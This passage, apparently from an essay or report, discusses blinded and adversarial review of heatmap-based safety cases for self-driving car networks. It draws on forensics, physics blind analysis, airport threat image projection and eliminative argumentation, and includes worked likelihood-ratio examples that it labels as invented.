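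Payment could also matter. Haddon-Cave observed that safety cases tend to give the answer the customer or designer wants, and an assessor who hopes for another contract has a reason to do the same, though the risk of a lawsuit or a ruined reputation discourages it. In a field experiment in Gujarat, India, published by Duflo and colleagues in 2013, pollution auditors reported more truthfully when the researchers assigned them to factories at random, paid them from a central fund and had others recheck some of their readings. The researchers made these changes together, so payment alone may not explain the result. The auditors had also been knowingly reporting false readings, whereas an assessor who overtrusts a heatmap believes what she writes.

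Access to the network probably matters most on this list, because an assessor who can run it on edited frames doesn't have to rely on how an explanation looks. Rae and Alexander suggest that contracts and poor communication can separate safety analysts from the people who design or operate a system. An assessor might, for example, be allowed to read the developer's report but not to submit her own images. She could still ask the developer to run tests she has designed, and insist on seeing every result.

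Rae and Alexander found that project schedules often assume that safety work will find no problems. An assessor who receives the file a week before the launch has time to read it, but reporting a fault would delay the launch. It would be easier for her to decide that something was wrong with the test.

Machine-learning skill should help a reviewer know when to distrust a heatmap, and in the survey by Kaur and colleagues, more experienced data scientists were less inclined to deploy a suspicious model. But an expert in building models isn't necessarily good at challenging them. Haddon-Cave quotes Tim Kelly, a safety researcher at the University of York, who said that a safety case needs one person skilled at developing it and another skilled at criticising it, and that the second is too often missing. Kelly also warned of an "illusion of pictures", in which complicated coloured diagrams of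 a safety argument make both their authors and their readers overconfident. His warning was not about heatmaps, and it comes from professional experience rather than an experiment.

The assessor also has crash records, simulations and test-track results. If these are strong, she may give the heatmaps so little weight that overtrusting them wouldn't change her decision. But a good driving record can also lead her to dismiss a heatmap that looks wrong, just as the Nimrod's years of service reassured the people responsible for its safety case. How much the record should reassure her depends on where the car has driven. She would learn almost nothing about how the car will respond to the billboard from a million kilometres in a city without it.

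## Blinded review

An assessor who reads a safety case from the beginning learns the developer's conclusion before she sees the evidence. In a blinded review, someone withholds information that could bias her, such as that conclusion, until she has recorded her own judgement. Some fields also plant fakes or faults among the real cases to measure how often people catch them. By using both methods, a developer or regulator could measure how much a heatmap helps real reviewers, a number that so far has been invented.

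### What to withhold

| Withheld until she has judged | Bias it addresses |
|---|---|
| The developer's conclusion, including headings such as "The network responds to pedestrians" | Checking only whether the picture fits the heading |
| The network's output on each frame | Approving the network because it got the frame right |
| Which network the explanation came from | Excusing an odd heatmap because the car has a good record |

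Withholding the network's output changes the reviewer's task the most. If she sees the frame and the heatmap but not the braking command, she has to work out from the heatmap what the network did. The quality testers who judged dog classifiers mainly by their labels could not have done so if the labels had been hidden.

Blinding removes one source of error but adds no information. Klein and Roodman stress in *Blind Analysis in Nuclear and Particle Physics* that it solves only the problem of experimenters' expectations influencing a result. If a heatmap method barely depends on what the network has learned, even an unbiased reviewer will learn little about the network from its maps.

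Adebayo and colleagues use "blinded" in a different sense, for participants who had not been told that a network might rely on a shortcut. Assessors are normally in this position, and it does not protect against bias. A blinded review should withhold only the developer's verdict and still give the assessor every warning about known hazards.

### A protocol for the braking example

Suppose a developer claims its network brakes for pedestrians at crossings. A coordinator who takes no part in the review prepares packets. Each packet contains a dozen frames and their explanations, all from one unnamed network. The review then has four steps.

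1. The reviewer looks at the plain frames and writes down which evidence the network should use and what would count against it. She might write that braking should depend on the pedestrian and the car's speed, and that she will fail any network whose maps repeatedly mark the same fixed object.
2. She receives packets from the candidate (the network up for release), mixed with packets from sound networks, packets from networks with seeded defects, and packets with sham explanations.
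3. For each packet, she predicts what the network would do on edited frames, such as whether it would still brake with the pedestrian removed. She then passes or fails the packet.
4. The coordinator reveals the sources. She can change her mind, but the record keeps both verdicts.

Engineers seed the billboard defect by pasting the billboard into training frames that contain pedestrians and retraining a copy of the network. They then use the spurious score to confirm that the copy brakes for billboards. The sound networks go through the same training without the billboard and must get a low score. The candidate can't serve as the sound example, because nobody knows yet whether it is sound.

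A sham explanation has to look plausible, or reviewers will reject it immediately. A salient-object detector could produce the sham heatmaps, and a video model with no access to the driving network could write the sham rationales. The coordinator should attach shams to both sound and defective networks. If reviewers given shams can still tell which networks are defective, they are using something else in the packet, and the genuine explanations deserve less credit for reviewers' success.

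Packets from sound and defective networks should also use the same frames and go to different reviewers, so that an awkward street can't explain why one packet fails and the other passes. Some of those frames must show the billboard, because reviewers can't find the defect without it.

The coordinator should stay out of the room. Klein and Roodman describe Clever Hans, a horse that seemed to do sums by pawing the ground. In 1907 the psychologist Oskar Pfungst arranged a trial in which nobody present knew both numbers, and Hans could no longer add them. He had been reading cues that people didn't know they were giving. Whoever hands over the packets should therefore not know which are defective.

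### What forty packets can show

Suppose reviewers pass 17 of 20 packets from sound networks and 12 of 20 from defective ones. (These numbers are invented, and leave out the candidate and the shams.) The likelihood ratio for a pass is

LR = (17/20) / (12/20) = 0.85 / 0.60 = 1.42

Another forty packets would give a somewhat different answer, so the estimate needs a margin of error. Statisticians usually calculate it on the logarithm of the ratio, because a ratio of 2 and a ratio of ½ are then equally far from no effect. The standard error is approximately

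SE = √(1/17 − 1/20 + 1/12 − 1/20) = √0.0422 = 0.205

The logarithm of 1.42 is 0.348, so the 95 percent interval runs from 0.348 − 1.96 × 0.205 to 0.348 + 1.96 × 0.205, or −0.054 to 0.751. Converting back from logarithms gives a likelihood ratio between 0.95 and 2.12.

That interval includes 1, so forty packets can't show that the review carries any information. If the ratio is 1.42, a reviewer who was 80 percent sure of the candidate before a pass should be 85 percent sure after it, but anything from 79 to 89 percent fits the data.

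Four times as many packets would halve the standard error. At the same rates, reviewers would pass 68 of 80 sound packets and 48 of 80 defective ones:

SE = √(1/68 − 1/80 + 1/48 − 1/80) = 0.103

The interval narrows to between 1.16 and 1.73. The developer could now say that a pass is some evidence, though weak, since it should raise the reviewer's confidence from 80 percent to between 82 and 87 percent.

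A fail would be stronger evidence than a pass. Reviewers failed 15 percent of the sound packets and 40 percent of the defective ones, a likelihood ratio of 0.375, so a fail would lower someone's confidence that a packet is sound from 80 percent to 60. Reviewers also missed 60 percent of the defective packets, which is worth reporting with any claim that experts have reviewed the heatmaps.

The formula assumes that every packet is an independent test. If all 80 defective packets come from four retrained networks, or one reviewer judges every packet, the true margin of error is wider than the formula gives. For the same reason, if ten of the candidate's packets all pass, that doesn't justify multiplying by 1.42 ten times.

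### Forensic examiners who see the evidence first

An assessor who hears that the developer's engineers are satisfied is in much the same position as a fingerprint examiner who hears that the suspect has confessed. *Cognitive Bias Affects Perception and Decision-Making in Simulated Facial Recognition Searches* describes an early experiment in which fingerprint examiners re-examined prints they had already judged. They changed 17 percent of their judgements after researchers led them to believe that the suspect had confessed or had an alibi. Only six examiners took part, so the percentage is rough. But according to a systematic review quoted in *The effects of contextual bias on face recognition decisions*, 29 studies in 14 forensic disciplines show an influence of confirmation bias.

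The psychologist Itiel Dror and colleagues proposed *linear sequential unmasking* as a remedy. The examiner studies the print from the crime scene and records its distinctive features before she sees the suspect's print. *Cognitive and human factors in legal layperson decision making* explains that the procedure also restricts the changes she can make afterwards and requires her to document them. It also mentions evidence line-ups, in which examiners must pick the matching print from among foils, much as the reviewer must judge the candidate among shams.

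The FBI moved towards this approach partly because of a mistake, according to *Biased and Biasing*. In 2004 its examiners matched a print from the Madrid train bombings to Brandon Mayfield, an American lawyer who had nothing to do with them. The Justice Department's inspector general found that circular reasoning had contributed, because features of Mayfield's print had influenced what examiners saw in the blurred print from Madrid. A reviewer would reason the same way if she saw a red patch on the road edge and then decided that road edges are sensible for a network to use. If she had already written that the network should use "the pedestrian and the car's speed", she would have to change her answer before accepting the road edge.

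*Evaluating the validity of testimony* describes an expanded version of the method, which puts the least biasing, most objective and most relevant information first. In a review with no planted packets, reviewers would start with the plain frames and driving logs, then see the results of tests on edited frames, then the explanations, and finally the developer's conclusion.

Some forensic scientists object that context makes their decisions more accurate. *Science, evidence, law, and justice* reports a reply by Bill Thompson, who modelled the decision mathematically. He found that the risk of convicting an innocent person can rise markedly if irrelevant information leads examiners to declare a match on weaker evidence.

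The objection is stronger for driving, because an assessor can't judge a braking event without knowing the car's speed, the weather and where the developer intends to operate. She should have that information from the start. It is harder to decide whether to show her a report that the car once braked beside a billboard on an empty road. The report would bias her against the network, but it is also the best lead she could get. She could give one verdict before reading it and another afterward, as long as she keeps both.

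These studies show that context sways experts, but they don't measure how many mistakes sequential unmasking prevents. The case for using it is therefore based mostly on evidence that it removes a known cause of error.

### Physicists who hide their own results

Physicists often blind their analyses. Stanford News (2015) interviewed the psychologist Robert MacCoun about an essay in *Nature* in which he and the physicist Saul Perlmutter recommended the practice to other sciences. Software adds noise or a hidden shift to the data, or scrambles the labels, so researchers decide how to analyse the data without knowing which result their choices favour. They can do more analysis after lifting the blind, but they have to report it as "post-blind", which marks it as less credible.

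A calculation by Klein and Roodman shows how little bias it takes to produce a false discovery. Imagine 2,500 events that contain no real signal, and ten selection rules that each keep 90 percent of them. If a physicist adjusts the rules while watching the result, and each ends up favouring the hoped-for signal by an average of 1 percent, the apparent signal is

(1.01¹⁰ − 1) × √(2,500 × 0.9¹⁰) ≈ 3.1 standard deviations

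An engineer who prepares heatmaps makes many small choices, such as the colour scale, the amount of smoothing and the network layer. She could make each one in good faith and still produce a red patch on the pedestrian that is due in large part to those choices.

She might also stop adjusting once the patch lands there. Klein and Roodman quote a similar suspicion that researchers measuring the speed of light in the 1930s looked for errors only until their result came close to the accepted value. To guard against this, the engineer could choose all the settings on a different network and freeze them before making any maps for the candidate.

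The evidence that such bias has distorted physics is circumstantial. Klein and Roodman found that past measurements of four quantities, including the neutron lifetime, tended to be closer to the previously published averages than to the modern values. They point out that a flawed technique shared by the measurements might also explain this.

Some blind analyses closely resemble a review with sham packets. *HSC Year 1 cosmology results with the minimal bias method* (2021) analysed three catalogues of galaxy shapes, one real and two fake, and nobody on the analysis team knew which was real. *Considerations in the Interpretation of Cosmological Anomalies* (2014) lists the secret insertion of false signals, which corresponds to seeding a defect, as a method of blind analysis. It does not count two teams analysing the same data in parallel as blinding, though people easily mistake it for that.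 By that standard, a developer who hires a second assessor to read the same conclusion has not made the review blind.

Blinding has proved workable in cosmology. *The DECADE cosmic shear project IV* (2025) reports that recent galaxy surveys made few or no changes to their analyses after unblinding. Nobody can say whether those surveys would have reached different results without blinding.

Klein and Roodman warn that none of their techniques, and perhaps no blind technique, can work when people identify signals by inspecting events one at a time. A reviewer reading heatmaps works this way. Physics therefore gives good support for blinding the engineer who chooses the settings, but much less for blinding the reviewer.

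They also take seriously the complaint that blinding can hide surprises. One physicist recalled a team so focused on suppressing background noise that it overlooked a decay it could have seen on the first day. A reviewer who only fills in boxes could similarly miss something strange, so the coordinator should leave a few packets unblinded for her to explore freely.

### Planted threats at airports

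Airports have long planted faults in the daily work of their security officers. In *threat image projection*, software inserts a stored X-ray image of a gun, knife or bomb into the image of a passenger's bag, and the officer soon learns whether she caught it. Under European Union rules, officers at many airports who fall below a minimum detection rate must retrain and pass a test before they screen bags again. *How Realistic Is Threat Image Projection for X-ray Baggage Screening?* (Riz à Porta, Sterchi and Schwaninger, 2022) reports an average detection rate of 88 percent at one European airport. The reviewers in the invented example caught 40 percent of the defective packets.

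But planted threats don't always look real. Riz à Porta and colleagues had 51 officers rate 600 such images from their own airport. The officers found that 24 percent contained visible artefacts, such as a weapon that seemed to pass through another object, and 26 percent showed an unlikely situation, such as a gun lying on top of a small purse. At least one of these problems affected 65 percent of the images when the threat lay among loose items in a tray, compared with 8 percent when it was in a bag. Officers could learn to look for the artefacts instead of the weapons.

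Reviewers could likewise learn to recognise the maps of a hastily retrained network. Seeded defects may also be easier to find because engineers can plant only faults they have thought of, and tend to make them strong enough to confirm that they are present. If natural defects passed review 75 percent of the time instead of 60 percent, the likelihood ratio would fall from 1.42 to 1.13. The measured ratio is therefore more likely to be too high than too low.

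A developer could reduce this problem by using an old version of its network with a shortcut that engineers later discovered and fixed, because that defect would not be artificial.

Planting faults may also make people better at finding real ones. People miss things more often when those things are rare, and assessors presumably see few networks with serious hidden shortcuts. Becker, Rodriguez and colleagues (2026), in *Reducing the low-prevalence effect with probe trials*, asked 102 students to look for a letter T among Ls. A T appeared in only 10 percent of the ordinary displays. When the researchers added 50 test displays, each followed by the correct answer, the students found more of the Ts in the ordinary displays, without a significant rise in false alarms.

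The benefit was narrow. In a second experiment the students looked for both T and O, and they improved more at finding a letter the more often it appeared in the planted displays. Eye tracking showed that their gaze went more readily to shapes like the planted letter, but they didn't examine more of each display. If the same holds for heatmaps (a big step from letters), a reviewer who practises on billboards will get better at spotting billboards but not at noticing that a network depends on blur, so the coordinator would have to seed many different defects.

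Defects are rarer in practice than in these packets, which also makes the measured pass rates look better than they should. A reviewer who knows that half of the packets are defective will be more suspicious than one who reads an ordinary safety case. The coordinator could make only one packet in ten defective, but would then need 800 packets to include 80 defective ones.

### Deciding before seeing the advice

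Writing down a judgement first is an example of *cognitive forcing*, which interrupts people as they make a decision so that they have to think. The idea comes from medicine and aviation, where checklists serve the same purpose. Buçinca, Malaya and Gajos (2021), in *To Trust or to Think*, tested cognitive forcing on 199 people recruited online. Participants looked at photographs of meals, picked the ingredient with the most carbohydrate and chose a replacement. A simulated AI recognised the right ingredient 75 percent of the time and explained its suggested replacements.

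Some participants saw the suggestion and explanation immediately. Others had to decide first and could then revise their decision, had to wait 30 seconds for the suggestion, or had to click a button to see it. The table combines these three forms of forcing and covers only the meals the AI got wrong.

| | Picked the right ingredient | Picked the AI's wrong ingredient |
|---|---|---|
| No AI | 49% | – |
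| Suggestion and explanation at once | 8% | 64% |
| Cognitive forcing | 27% | 48% |

Forcing clearly reduced overreliance, but people were still much worse off than if they had never seen the AI's advice. The three forms did not differ significantly, so the experiment is no evidence that deciding first works better than a 30-second wait. When participants had to get both the ingredient and the replacement right, the fall in overreliance (from 30 to 26 percent) could be due to chance. Forcing also made no difference to accuracy across all meals.

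Participants found the forcing designs more complex, and those who trusted the AI more tended to do worse when it was wrong. *An Experimental Comparison of Cognitive Forcing Functions for Execution Plans* (2026) warns that too much interruption can harm performance. A reviewer who has to fill in a form for each of 160 packets may start doing it without thinking.

Deciding first can also make people stubborn. Gor, Sung and colleagues (2026), in *AI, Take the Wheel*, recorded 23 experienced trivia players who competed in teams. Each team agreed on an answer, then saw suggestions from two AI systems with explanations, and could change its answer. When a team's answer was wrong and one of the systems agreed with it, the team failed to switch to the correct alternative 64.5 percent of the time. Stronger teams were especially prone to this. Every team answered first, so the study can't show whether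 they would have done better by seeing the suggestions from the start. It is somewhat encouraging that teams gave up wrong answers 12 percent more often when an explanation cited specific clues from the question.

Unlike the experienced doctors in the medical trials, an assessor has no diagnosis to write down first, so the most she can commit to in advance is a standard for what would count for and against the network. The first part is of little use alone. If she writes only "the network should use the pedestrian", a red patch on the pedestrian will feel like confirmation, as the AI's agreement did to the trivia teams. Writing down what would count against the network gives her something specific to look for.

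### What it would cost

If each packet takes 45 minutes, 160 packets take 120 hours, or 15 hours for each of eight reviewers. The networks could cost more than the reviewers' time. Training dozens of full driving networks just to plant faults in them would be extravagant. Adjusting copies of an existing network is cheaper, but may leave traces that reviewers learn to spot. A developer could reuse the packets for later releases as long as the explanation method and the type of network stayed the same and nobody leaked the answers. A regulator could also keep a shared collection of packets, as airports keep libraries of threat images.

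A developer with a limited budget should pay for tests on edited frames first. In the invented examples, passing such a test raised the odds that the network was free of the shortcut by a factor of 18, compared with 1.42 for passing the blinded review. The blinded review makes sense when a safety case relies on explanations, because someone then has to say how strong they are as evidence. If the developer can't, the assessor can treat the explanations' likelihood ratio as 1 and judge the network on the rest of the evidence.

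None of the driving studies described earlier asked people to tell defective driving networks from sound ones. The experiments by Adebayo and colleagues come closest to this, but they used dog classifiers and no sham explanations. Developers may have run private trials on driving networks. MacCoun wants researchers to test blind analysis like any other treatment, by measuring its benefits and drawbacks. A published trial with professional assessors would do this for the blinded review of heatmaps.

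## Adversarial review

A blinded review can show that heatmaps are weak evidence without revealing what is wrong with a particular network. In an adversarial review, a reviewer's job is to show that a claim about the network, or the evidence for it, fails. The reviewer proposes *defeaters*, which are reasons why the claim, the evidence or the inference from the evidence to the claim may be wrong.

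### One claim and five doubts

Suppose a safety case claims that "the network brakes because it sees the pedestrian" and supports this with forty heatmaps, each with a red patch on a pedestrian at a crossing. An adversarial reviewer can grant that all forty look right and then ask how the claim could still be false.

| Defeater | Test that would settle it | What the test requires |
|---|---|---|
| The car brakes just as hard without the pedestrian | Edit the pedestrian out and rerun the network | Running the network on new images |
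| The heatmaps would look the same if the network used the crossing markings | Train a copy to rely on the markings and see where its heatmaps fall | A copy that engineers can retrain |
| Another heatmap method marks another region | Cover each region in turn and compare the change in braking | Running the network on new images |
| The developer selected the frames | Draw frames at random from the full driving log | The log, and heatmaps for the frames she draws |
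| The heatmaps came from an earlier version of the network | Compare version numbers | The developer's records |

She can settle only the doubt about versions from paperwork. For the others, she or the developer has to run or retrain the network.

Removing the pedestrian needs a control, because the edit may leave a smudge that the network could react to. She should also edit out a litter bin in the same way, and use frames in which the car has no other reason to brake.

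Even a network that passes this test can have a dangerous fault. Suppose she edits the pedestrian and the crossing markings separately and together, and gets these average braking commands in m/s² (the numbers are invented):

| | Markings visible | Markings erased |
|---|---|---|
| Pedestrian visible | 3.0 | 0.4 |
| Pedestrian removed | 0.2 | 0.1 |

With the markings visible, removing the pedestrian almost stops the braking, so the red patch correctly shows that the network responds to the pedestrian. But the patch doesn't show that the network brakes only for pedestrians on marked crossings and would hit someone who crossed elsewhere. The US National Transportation Safety Board found a comparable gap in the Uber test car that killed a pedestrian in Arizona in 2018. Its designers had not allowed for people who cross the road away from a crossing.

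The heatmaps helped here only in choosing which object to edit first. Afroogh and colleagues propose that experts verify a system's outputs instead of trying to explain them. In this example, that would work only if the experts thought to erase the markings, because the network's outputs on the original frames were all correct.

### Eliminative argumentation and Assurance 2.0

*Eliminative Induction* (Goodenough, Weinstock and Klein, 2013) sorts defeaters into three kinds. A *rebutting* defeater is a counterexample to the claim, such as a car that brakes without the pedestrian. An *undermining* defeater is a reason to doubt the evidence itself, such as heatmaps that came from the wrong version. An *undercutting* defeater is a circumstance in which the conclusion might still be false even if the evidence is sound. The doubts about the markings, the second heatmap method and the choice of frames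 are all undercutting, because the forty heatmaps do mark pedestrians.

In their method, now called *eliminative argumentation*, confidence in a claim grows only as people identify reasons to doubt it and remove them. They write this as i|n, or "i out of n". In an example about whether the keypad markings on a medical device are unambiguous, evidence removes four of six doubts, so confidence is 4|6, which isn't a fraction or a probability. They also say a successful test means nothing until someone says which doubt it removes. By that standard the forty heatmaps add no confidence, since they remove none of the five doubts in the table.

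The count can mislead. If the reviewer has dealt with every doubt except whether the car would brake without the pedestrian, her confidence is 4|5, but the remaining doubt is the one that could refute the claim. A developer could also improve the count by splitting one easy doubt into ten. Goodenough and colleagues say they care mainly about which doubts remain, so a safety case should list those doubts and not just report the score.

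Assurance 2.0 is a method for writing safety cases that builds a positive argument and records doubts about it, called defeaters. In *Defeaters and Eliminative Argumentation In Assurance 2.0*, Bloomfield, Netkachova and Rushby (2024) explain that an open doubt makes the claim it affects "unsupported", and that this status passes up through the argument to the top claim. The team must then refute the doubt, change the case (and perhaps the car), or justify accepting the doubt as a tolerable residual risk.

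The method also separates what a piece of evidence is from what it means. "The heatmap marks the pedestrian" is a measurement, while "the network uses the pedestrian" is a conclusion that needs its own justification. To judge whether evidence E supports a claim C, Bloomfield and colleagues suggest measures such as

log [ P(E | C) / P(E | not C) ]

This is the logarithm of the likelihood ratio. In the earlier invented examples, the ratio was 1.2 for a heatmap that looked right and 18 for a pass on edited frames, so the logarithms are 0.18 and 2.89. In Assurance 2.0, a value close to zero leaves the conclusion unsupported, so the heatmap would not be enough. Reviewers don't have to use numbers, but they have to ask how likely the evidence would be if the claim were false.

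### When explanation methods disagree

A reviewer looking for a defeater can often find one by running a second explanation method. Krishna, Han and colleagues (2022) interviewed 25 data scientists for *The Disagreement Problem in Explainable Machine Learning*, and 21 said they had often seen explanation methods disagree about the same prediction.

The researchers then compared six methods. For photographs, they measured how similarly pairs of methods ranked the pixels by importance. The correlation between Integrated Gradients and SmoothGrad was 0.001, which is almost no agreement. But LIME and KernelSHAP, a version of SHAP, had a correlation of 0.90 when they scored larger regions of the picture.

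The figure of 0.001 may exaggerate how different two heatmaps would look to a reviewer, because both can put a red patch on the same pedestrian and still rank the pixels inside it differently. LIME and KernelSHAP work in much the same way, so they could agree because they make the same mistakes. Leavitt and Morcos add that many methods give different maps for two networks that always produce the same outputs, so a disagreement may reflect the methods more than the network.

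Krishna and colleagues also asked 25 researchers and practitioners to choose between conflicting explanations of a network that predicted reoffending. About a third of the time, people preferred a method for general reasons, such as its theory or how recently it was published. In another 32 percent of cases, they chose the explanation that better matched their intuition. In effect, they accepted the more plausible explanation when the disagreement should have made them doubt both.

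Fourteen of the participants had encountered such disagreements at work. Seven used personal rules of thumb to resolve them, five had no method, and two suggested measuring faithfulness. The paper's widely quoted figure of 86 percent combines the first two groups, 12 of these 14 people. In the experiment, participants saw only charts and couldn't run the network. An adversarial reviewer who can run the network can cover each region in turn and find out which one affects the braking.

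Developers may also be able to remove the disagreement through training. *Reckoning with the Disagreement Problem* (2023) proposes letting developers control how much explanation methods disagree when they train a network. Agreement between two methods would then be weaker evidence that either is faithful, much as a readable heatmap is weaker evidence when a developer has trained the network to produce one.

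### Experience with listing doubts

Engineers have used eliminative argumentation on large systems. Millet, Diemert and colleagues describe an argument for the system that protects CERN's Large Hadron Collider, with 509 nodes such as claims, doubts and pieces of evidence. BlackBerry QNX makes an operating system used in cars, and its *Experience with Assurance Case Preparation* credits the method with casting a "harsh, cold light" on the company's safety arguments. Both accounts come from the method's users, and a single project can't show how many faults people would have found without it. Diemert, Shortt and Weber (2024), who interviewed practitioners, note that little is known about how people use confidence assessment methods in practice.

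Diemert, Goodenough and colleagues (2023), in *Incremental Assurance Through Eliminative Argumentation*, applied the method to part of a safety case for air traffic control. They warn that listing doubts does not by itself remove confirmation bias. Listing them changes the question from whether the evidence supports the claim to whether anyone has missed a doubt.

Language models might help with the second question. *AI-Supported Eliminative Argumentation* (Viger, 2025) reports an assessment of 171 defeaters that a model wrote for existing safety cases. About half gave concrete information about what was wrong, where and why, and only about 5 percent were beyond repair. In a separate study, eight practitioners used the model while developing safety cases and adopted about 32 percent of its suggestions. People and the model each found defeaters that the other missed. However, adopting a defeater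 means only that someone thought the doubt worth recording, whether or not it exposed a fault.

### Arguing against a claim one believes

A reviewer who already believes that the network is sound may struggle to look for defeaters. In 1984, psychologists Charles Lord, Mark Lepper and Elizabeth Preston had students with strong views on the death penalty evaluate research on both sides. Telling students to be fair and unbiased did little to reduce their bias. Asking them whether they would have judged a study the same way if it had produced the opposite result helped more. An engineer could similarly ask herself, "Would I trust this heatmap method if the red patch were on the billboard?"

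Assigning someone to disagree may be worthwhile, though it may help less than sincere dissent. In experiments published in 2001, Charlan Nemeth and colleagues compared people who sincerely disagreed with a group and people assigned to act as devil's advocates. Sincere dissenters stimulated more original thinking, while devil's advocates tended to make people think of further arguments for their original view. A manager who appoints an adversary could therefore leave the team more confident than before. However, Charles Schwenk's 1990 meta-analysis of experiments found that people made better decisions with a devil's advocate than when they relied on an expert's recommendation alone.

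Unlike those critics, who had only arguments, an adversarial reviewer can produce results. If she shows the team a log of the car braking for a billboard on an empty road, they should be persuaded that there is a fault, whether or not she sincerely believed there was one.

Software can also present both sides. In 2023, Tim Miller proposed that decision aids show evidence for and against each hypothesis the user is considering, instead of recommending an answer. Thao Le, Miller and colleagues tested a version of this in 2024. Compared with when they got a recommendation and explanation, people made more accurate decisions and relied less on the AI when it was wrong, but rejected good advice slightly more often.

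For a driving network, such a display might compare "the network uses the pedestrian" with "the network uses the crossing markings". Its usefulness would still depend on the quality of the evidence. If both columns came from unfaithful heatmaps, the comparison would look balanced to the reviewer, but the evidence would be bad on both sides.

### Trivial doubts, blind spots and undertrust

One objection to adversarial review is that anyone can produce endless doubts. Goodenough and colleagues accept this, but answer that in practice people stop when no further doubt is credible. Reviewers may disagree about when that is. *Automating Quality Assessment of LLM-Generated Defeaters* (Rohlinger, Ratiu and Wagner, 2026) measured agreement between the ratings that two experts had given the model-written defeaters in Viger's collection. Cohen's kappa, which is 1 for perfect agreement and 0 for the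 agreement expected by chance, ranged from −0.02 to 0.44.

The lowest agreement figure overstates how much the two experts disagreed. It comes from their ratings of the reasons given in defeaters for a cruise control system. They gave the same rating to 42 of the 75, but both used the top rating so often that chance alone would have produced about as many matches. Still, the ratings are a poor basis for deciding which defeaters to ignore.

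One of those defeaters is that the cruise control system relies on a black box whose internal functioning nobody has analysed. This applies to any driving network and gives the reviewer nothing specific to check. *Defeater Cards* (Gohar, Hunter and colleagues, 2026) proposes a standard form for recording each doubt's rationale, scope and severity, partly to prevent frivolous challenges, but the form has not yet been tested with users. A reviewer could also require anyone who raises a defeater to name an observation that would settle it. That would rule out the black-box objection but not the doubt about the crossing markings.

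Viger argues that a language model's mistakes in this role lead to excessive caution rather than danger, because they create false doubt and not false confidence. This may not hold if the model makes many mistakes. A reviewer who has dismissed a hundred bad defeaters may skim the next one, and a score of 100|101 looks impressive even if the one remaining doubt is about the billboard.

Adversaries may also share the developer's blind spots. Ecologists estimate how many animals they have missed by comparing two separate catches, and reviewers could do the same with doubts. If two people list n₁ and n₂ defeaters and m appear on both lists, the estimated total is

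N = n₁ × n₂ / m

Suppose two people each list 20 defeaters, and 10 appear on both lists. The estimated total is 40, and they have found 30 between them, so about 10 are missing. The formula assumes that the two people search independently and that every defeater is equally easy to find. If they trained together and think alike, they might have 16 in common. The estimated total then falls to 25, and since they have found 24, only one seems to be missing. Yet both may have missed the camera blur. An adversary from outside the company, or a language model used alongside people, could reduce the overlap.

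Finally, a determined adversary may make people trust a good network too little, which could delay a car that would have prevented crashes. Suppose an adversary raises serious objections to 95 percent of defective networks and 90 percent of sound ones. The likelihood ratio of an objection is then 1.06, so an objection is almost no evidence of a defect. An untested objection should therefore lead to a test and not directly to a rejection. It also helps if someone other than the adversary makes the release decision.

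### Adversarial and blinded review compared

An adversarial reviewer looks for the particular fault in the network being considered for release, and can reveal a dangerous one with a single edited frame. A blinded review measures how well reviewers distinguish sound networks from defective ones, and it needs dozens of packets to produce a meaningful result.

If the adversary finds nothing, however, the result is hard to interpret without knowing how good she is at finding faults. The coordinator of a blinded review could measure this by seeding defects in some of the networks she reviews. Suppose she finds 70 percent of the defects and her tests never confirm a fault in a sound network. A search that finds nothing then has a likelihood ratio of 1 / 0.30 = 3.3, and should raise confidence that a network is sound from 80 to 93 percent. If she finds 5 percent of the defects, the ratio is 1.05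 and confidence should rise to just 81 percent.

The two reviews also need different information. The adversary should see everything from the start, including any report of the car braking beside a billboard, so anyone doing both reviews should do the blinded one first.
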